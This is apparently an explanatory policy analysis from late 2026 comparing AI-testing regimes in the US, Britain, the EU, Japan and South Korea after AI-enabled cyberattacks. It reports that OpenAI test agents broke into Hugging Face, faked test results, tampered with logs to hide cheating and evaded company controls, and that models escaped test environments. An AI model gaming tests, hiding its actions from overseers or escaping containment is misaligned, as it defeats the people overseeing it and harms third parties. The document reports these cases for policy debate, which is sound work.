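Narayan had told *Fortune* on 28 September that "testing is good but clearly insufficient", as Stan (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. He was answering a question about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan was more concerned about present risks, including cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and models that go beyond what people asked them to do.

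He mainly wanted to add better defence, because he reasoned that the risks had grown and countries had to protect themselves as well as test models. The October programme for finding flaws in government systems follows from this view. It would help against a criminal using any model, including one that AISI had never tested.

He also wanted better ways to verify developers' claims, and said the government would explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help. Hardware might eventually let outsiders check how a company has trained or used a model without relying on the company's word. Britain also planned to seek shared principles on AI in 2027 through its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The White House had reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

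On 12 October Narayan urged developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". At the time, Britain had no general power to stop companies from releasing such systems.

### The European Union's compulsory system

The EU already required more of developers than Britain was proposing. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also add a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or reach.

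The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk. Developers can use a code of practice to show they comply, and it lists offensive hacking among the risks they should assess.

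The developer carries out or arranges the evaluation and does not need a government licence to release the model. But the Commission can demand information and conduct its own evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers put the Act in the strongest of the four degrees of change, although most of the Commission's leverage comes after release.

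The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. By December 2026 it had held that power for only four months, too short a time to judge how strictly the Commission will use it. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU adopted the AI Act before the first well-documented extortion with a coding agent, so it cannot be a response to the attacks of 2025 and 2026. It shows that lawmakers can make evaluation compulsory without a wave of AI-enabled crime to justify it. The Act probably would not have prevented much of the ARTEX activity, because small, cheap models can fall below its computing threshold.

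### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea already had AI laws when criminals used ARTEX against financial institutions in both countries in 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks, and to have a process for dealing with safety incidents. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the requirements cover fewer models. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the law had little force when the attacks happened.

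Japan's law on AI, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes research and use. The government can investigate problems and advise companies, but the law has no penalties for developers who ignore it. In the same month, Japan passed a separate law on "active cyber defence", which lets the government monitor some communications data and disable servers used in serious attacks. That law is due to take full effect by 2027. It gives Japan a way to act against an attacker who uses a foreign model, but it was passed before ARTEX became known.

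It is unclear whether the autumn attacks led either government to tighten its rules for AI models or adopt new defensive measures. Both countries passed their existing laws before the attacks, so those laws are not evidence either way.

### Attacks and rules compared

The table compares reported attacks with rules for AI developers at the beginning of December 2026.

| Place | Reported attacks with AI agents | Rules before the autumn | Change since then |
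|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies | Voluntary testing | Voluntary accord, with reporting standards under discussion |
| South Korea | Personal information on roughly 67,000 people taken from financial institutions | Compulsory risk management for the largest systems, without fines at first | Unclear |
| Japan | Financial institutions attacked, total unknown | Guidance without penalties | Unclear |
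| Canada | Incidents confirmed by its cyber centre, total unknown | Not compared here | Warning to organisations |
| Britain | Total unknown | Voluntary testing | Powers over some developers proposed |
| European Union | Total unknown | Compulsory evaluation by developers | Enforcement of the 2024 law |

The strength of the rules does not match the severity of the reported attacks. The EU had the strictest system before the attacks began. The United States confirmed many incidents but kept model testing voluntary. Britain proposed legal powers without publishing evidence that AI-enabled crime had hit it harder than other countries.

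This is only a rough comparison, because a country that investigates attacks thoroughly will appear to have suffered more. Legislation also takes longer than a few months, so South Korea or Japan could still tighten its rules in 2027.

Other differences between the countries may matter more. Most of the leading Western developers are based in the United States. Britain depends on foreign companies for the models it tests, so it has a stronger reason to want a legal right of access.

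## Whether voluntary testing is adequate: the arguments

Under the American scheme, a developer may refuse a test, officials judge the results in secret, and a bad result does not block a release. Critics disagree about which of these features to change. For example, Congress could make tests compulsory but let developers choose the tester, or it could fund independent testers whom developers could still refuse. Defenders of the scheme expect a law to do more harm than good, while many security specialists would rather focus on fixing the weak systems that attackers break into.

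### Who should do the testing

Some of the most detailed evidence about the Hugging Face break-in comes from staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, whom OpenAI invited to investigate. METR's president argued on 30 September, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days hiding their cheating on the test, partly by trying to interfere with the logs.

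Johnson reports that, according to Painter, METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and OpenAI tightly controls access to its unreleased models. The researchers could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restricted what they could say about the rest. Readers therefore cannot tell whether METR left a subject out because it found nothing or because it had agreed not to discuss it.

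The invitation produced a detailed and embarrassing account, so voluntary access can work. But OpenAI let METR in after a break-in that was already public, and a company has less reason to invite outsiders to examine a problem nobody else has noticed. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, because no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate.

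Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for more independent testing in a letter of 13 October. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models for hacking ability, biological and chemical dangers, and a tendency to escape from test environments. They also wanted universities and private companies to run tests.

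The senators' main reason was the behaviour of AI companies' own models. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That total includes unexpected actions of many kinds, not just break-ins. METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers, some of which involved agents that had only faked results.

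The committee's summary of the October letter asks that federal centres have the capacity to test models, which is different from requiring developers to submit them. Better staff and equipment would improve the testing of models from cooperative companies, but would not help with a model that its developer does not submit.

The Federation of American Scientists also wants to keep the scheme voluntary. It wants research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff, to check the NSA's work. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the qualifications a company needs to become a "trusted partner" with early access to a model.

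The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The centres would be independent of the companies, but their independence from the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking, is less clear because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

### Tests that developers could not refuse

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the most detailed case for mandatory testing, which would apply to his own company. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass an inspection before they carry passengers. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed the June executive order, proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a set amount of training computation. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. It would test for dangers from hacking, biological weapons,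 loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Under this plan the government could block or reverse a release, but only because of one of the four dangers, and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to report serious incidents promptly. Anthropic's accompanying legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let a federal law override state laws on the safety matters it covered. In return for the new duties, developers would not have to follow different rules on those matters in each state.

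In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for more. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training as well as release. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first.

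His main argument is that a company that chooses to take extra care may lose customers to a rival that does not, so each has a reason to take less care unless all of them must follow the same rules. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Anthropic had just delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which shows some willingness to accept a disadvantage, though a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

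The evaluators inside companies would address harm that occurs before a model reaches a pre-release test. A government test just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, made a similar recommendation to the Senate subcommittee, calling for independent evaluations throughout a model's development and closer monitoring during training and testing.

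Making testing mandatory might achieve little on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish in time. The institute counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster than a new industry of private testers could.

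| Arrangement | May a developer refuse? | Who tests? | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present American scheme | Yes | The NSA and CAISSI | No |
| Cantwell and Rounds, October | The committee's summary mentions no duty to take part | Federal laboratories, universities and companies | The summary mentions no such power |
| Federation of American Scientists | Yes | Agencies, with federally funded research centres as a check | No |
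| Framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology | No | CAISI | No |
| Amodei's essay after the June order | No, above a computing threshold | A government agency or authorised private testers | Yes, for four kinds of danger |

Several members of Congress wanted the strongest kind of control even before the autumn attacks. On 4 June, two days after President Trump signed the testing order, Democrats at a House hearing called the voluntary approach dangerously insufficient, according to Legis1. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that was out of control and threatened lives or the economy, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. The bill is better suited to an accident like the one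 at Hugging Face than to a criminal attack in which the model is following its user's instructions.

### The case against a testing law

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established industry is shaping the rules to keep out competitors. His argument is mostly about fixed costs. A large developer with one family of models can spread the cost of an audit over an enormous business, while a small company that adapts models for many customers might have to pay for a separate audit for each one.

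Sacks made a narrower objection in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold the EU uses to presume systemic risk. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He worried that a fixed threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley as computation became cheaper.

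Both objections have partial answers. Congress could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or pay for the tests itself, which would be manageable if the rule covered only about five companies. But a higher threshold would exempt more small models, and AI safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note in reply to Sacks. Exempting all small models would leave out the kind that most of the known ARTEX users chose, but covering them would impose the costs Sacks describes.

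Amodei's commercial interest is a weaker argument against his plan, because people draw opposite conclusions from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), the critic Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. He also objects to giving Amodei so much influence, but he thinks the existing race between "unencumbered tech companies" is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Sacks sees the company's interest as a reason to distrust new rules, while Karpf sees it as a reason not to let the industry police itself.

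Other developers support limits in general without backing every part of Amodei's plan. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. Yet *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

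Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, in which courts hold developers responsible for harm, to government approval of models. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without a government test, and it applies to dangers that no tester thought of. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, also wants developers to pay for damage their agents cause. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his call for new regulation as a break with much of his party and the White House.

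Victims could probably sue a developer more easily over an accident than over a crime committed with its model. In the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI was clearly running the agents that attacked the company. But if a gang uses a model to rob a bank, the developer can answer that the gang committed the crime, and the bank may never learn which model the gang used. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law might cover some harm by AI agents, but he urged them to consider strict liability for the worst kinds, such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless.

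Competition with China is the other common argument against mandatory testing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at the same hearing. Gary Peters, a Democrat, was also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate freely.

How much required testing would reduce the American lead depends on the rule. In AISI's summer tests, the best open-weight models were four to five months behind the best closed ones on short hacking tasks. A 30-day test would use up perhaps a fifth to a quarter of that gap if the developer did nothing else in the meantime, and less if it tested the model while preparing for release. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would use up more. It would also apply to the research that produces the next model, so delays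 could add up across generations.

A better argument for voluntary testing is that it builds trust. A developer that does not fear a veto has less reason to hide a worrying result, and the NSA may learn more from willing engineers than from lawyers who are required to answer its questions. Both sides have to share secrets, since the agency knows how foreign hackers work and the company knows how its model works. Amodei himself acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. In 2023 and 2024, he thought a law written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

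Such cooperation is fragile, however. Anthropic stopped outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities for part of the summer, possibly for good reasons, and the government had no right under its scheme to insist that the testing continue. Voluntary testing works best with companies that already want the government's help, which are probably not the ones that worry critics most.

### Putting defence first

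An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, illustrates the case for ordinary security measures. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the Senate subcommittee that an AI system had directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and had rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for such attacks, but not creating new kinds of attack.

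The utility did not need to know which model the attacker was using, or whether anyone had tested it. The same precaution works against an American model, a Chinese one or a person running a script. But Gaudette also said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, so good advice alone will not protect them. He wanted Congress to update the rules for sharing information about attacks and to give operators a clearer federal contact during an attack.

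*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes a much larger programme of defence. It recommends that organisations use frontier models to find their own weaknesses, repair them quickly and then watch continuously for attacks. Congress would help pay for this at organisations that cannot afford it, such as local utilities and volunteer-run software projects. CISA would design a national system for tracking breaches, which could help with the lack of reliable counts.

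CSIS does not treat defence as a substitute for testing. It supports the 30-day review in the June order, and wants it to be as open as possible and followed by a less formal review by a wider group after release. It also admits that the best results from AI-based defence still come from pilot projects and controlled settings. Attackers might move faster than defenders while organisations replace their old methods, and advance warning of a dangerous model would be most useful during that period.

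Satya Thallam is more sceptical about the focus on models. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Lawfare, 2026), he argues that the summer's break-ins happened because the companies had built faulty test environments, not because the models were too capable to contain. He says that security standards several years old would have prevented the failures. He thinks the remedy would be the same whether or not Anthropic exaggerated the powers of Mythos. Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

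The summer's events support much of this, since the barriers were weak and OpenAI missed early warnings. But OpenAI's agents had also spent weeks learning to get around the company's controls. A test environment strong enough for one generation of models may be too weak for the next, and someone has to measure a model's abilities to know how strong the environment should be.

Security specialists interviewed for the CyberScoop article *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* wanted a calmer debate but took the danger seriously. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about the end of the world. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommended monitoring what AI agents do and limiting what they can access, and accepted that this might make them slower and less capable.

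Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police. His objection is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but it is not an argument against testing. Several of the people Johnson spoke to also criticised the lack of federal oversight and of truly independent review.

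Defensive work can also disrupt services. Clayton attributed the mid-November outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Organisations were taking systems down for updates, he told Fox Business, and "they're not coming back as expected in all cases." If he was right, that is another reason to treat testing and defence as complementary, because advance notice of a model's abilities would let organisations spread such repairs over a longer period.

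### An American law and Chinese models

Most of the known ARTEX users chose Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. This is the hardest fact for supporters of compulsory testing to answer, because an American law would have faced several obstacles to stopping these attacks.

1. DeepSeek develops its models in China, where American officials cannot enforce a testing order. Congress could make a test the price of doing business in the United States, but a criminal in another country has no need of DeepSeek's American business.
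2. If DeepSeek had cooperated, its Flash models might well have passed. Even the larger DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on one of AISI's simulated networks than an older American model. A test that looks for the most dangerous models would probably have found others more worrying.
3. If a Flash model had failed, the United States would have had no way to recall any copies that attackers had downloaded.

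So the objection is right about these attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals carried out 100 break-ins, 80 with Chinese models and 20 with American ones. A law that made every American model useless for crime could have prevented at most 20 of them. If the attackers had switched to a Chinese model and still succeeded in half of those 20, the law would have prevented only ten.

The real proportions are unknown. The objection also concerns only one purpose of testing, and a law that fails to stop this year's attacks might still be useful for other reasons.

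One possible reason to test the best American model is early warning. If cheap models tend to catch up with expensive ones, the test gives defenders some idea of what criminals will be able to do later. CSIS wrote that most assessments expected China to match the new American models in slightly less than a year, if it had not done so already. AISI measured a shorter gap. Either gap would give defenders time to fix newly found software flaws.

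The warning would have helped less against ARTEX, which mostly exploited weaknesses that organisations already knew they should fix. A law requiring tests would add warning only if a leading developer withdrew from its testing agreement or a new developer declined to make one. Defenders can act only on what the government tells them, so a secret test result is of little use to defenders such as hospitals.

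Another reason for a law is that criminals misuse American models too, as suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did with Claude. CSIS warns that attackers can get around the safeguards on closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. An American law could apply to American developers, who can change a closed model's safeguards even after release.

However, Anthropic had been letting the government test its models since 2024, and criminals misused Claude anyway. Making the same test compulsory might not have helped. Tests with the safeguards off, such as AISI's, measure what a model can do but not how easily a criminal can get it to help. A test aimed at crime would leave the safeguards on and pay skilled people to defeat them. If they succeeded, the government would need the power to delay the release until the developer fixed the problem. The need for that power is a stronger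 argument for compulsion than early warning is, although some criminals would switch to a Chinese model.

Congress could also regulate how Americans use foreign models. Rep. Andy Ogles, a Republican who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, had opened a joint investigation of Chinese models with the House committee on China, according to Legis1. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years.

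These restrictions would protect agencies and companies from flaws or hidden instructions in a model they rely on. They would hardly affect a gang abroad, because it does not seek federal contracts. A rule for companies that host models would do more against the attackers, some of whom ran their agents on stolen accounts. Hosts can see unusual account use whatever country the model comes from, so Congress could require them to watch for it and report it. They still would not detect an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

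The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. That might draw honest companies away from Chinese products, but criminals could download the American models too. The proposal would therefore make pre-release testing more important, because it would be the last chance to prevent misuse of those models.

### Who changed their minds, and what they cited

The clearest recorded change of opinion about testing is Amodei's, and he did not cite a rise in AI-enabled crime as a reason. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents. Amodei had concluded that it was too early to require more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that disclosure and reporting were no longer enough, and gave Mythos Preview as the most important example of why. He was worried about what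 such a model could do to banks and infrastructure.

Amodei's position hardened again over the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that developers must slow down. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, and calls this a new stance.

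The table compares earlier and later statements by a company leader, a lawmaker and a White House adviser.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | What the person cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025: disclosure by developers | June 2026: compulsory tests and power to block a release | Mythos Preview |
| Maria Cantwell, senator | Before October: federal agencies should lead frontier testing | October: more independent testing; November: AI tools for defence | October: models that escaped tests; November: intrusions in Japan and flaws found with AI |
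| David Sacks, White House adviser | September: liability, not government approval | October: some ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies; November: "regulatory capture" | Costs to smaller companies |

In September, Sacks told CBS News that safety was the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). His October remark was a small concession, but his November criticism of Amodei suggests that his basic view had not changed.

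Before the autumn attacks, Cantwell had argued at a hearing on AI and telecommunications that the government should test models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. She and Rounds emphasised a different remedy in their second letter than in their first.

The senators sent the second letter to Clayton on 17 November, four days after the FBI's ARTEX alert. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that the country's defences "are not keeping pace" with AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses. They cited intrusions in Japan, misuse of Chinese models and banks that could not tell customers' AI agents from rogue ones. In response, they mainly asked for defensive tools that find flaws, test repairs and block attacks, with CISA in charge of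 getting them to banks, hospitals and utilities. They also wanted security standards for AI agents and a national competition to shorten the time between finding a flaw and protecting against it.

These senators asked for testing in their first letter, about models escaping from AI companies, and for defence in their second, about attacks on other organisations, which suggests that they connected different problems with different remedies. They may have meant the second letter to add to the first, so it doesn't show that they had lost interest in testing. But it is poor evidence that the autumn attacks made them want stricter testing.

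Serving security officials have said less about whether tests should be compulsory. Clayton, who leads the federal task force on AI, spoke in November about using AI to find and repair flaws. The officials from the White House, the FBI and CISA who spoke at the September conference also emphasised basic security. Those remarks fit the defence-first position, and none shows a change of mind about testing. Officials who had privately changed their minds would have little reason to say so while the administration favoured voluntary agreements, so officials' public statements are weaker evidence of their views than Amodei's essays are of his.
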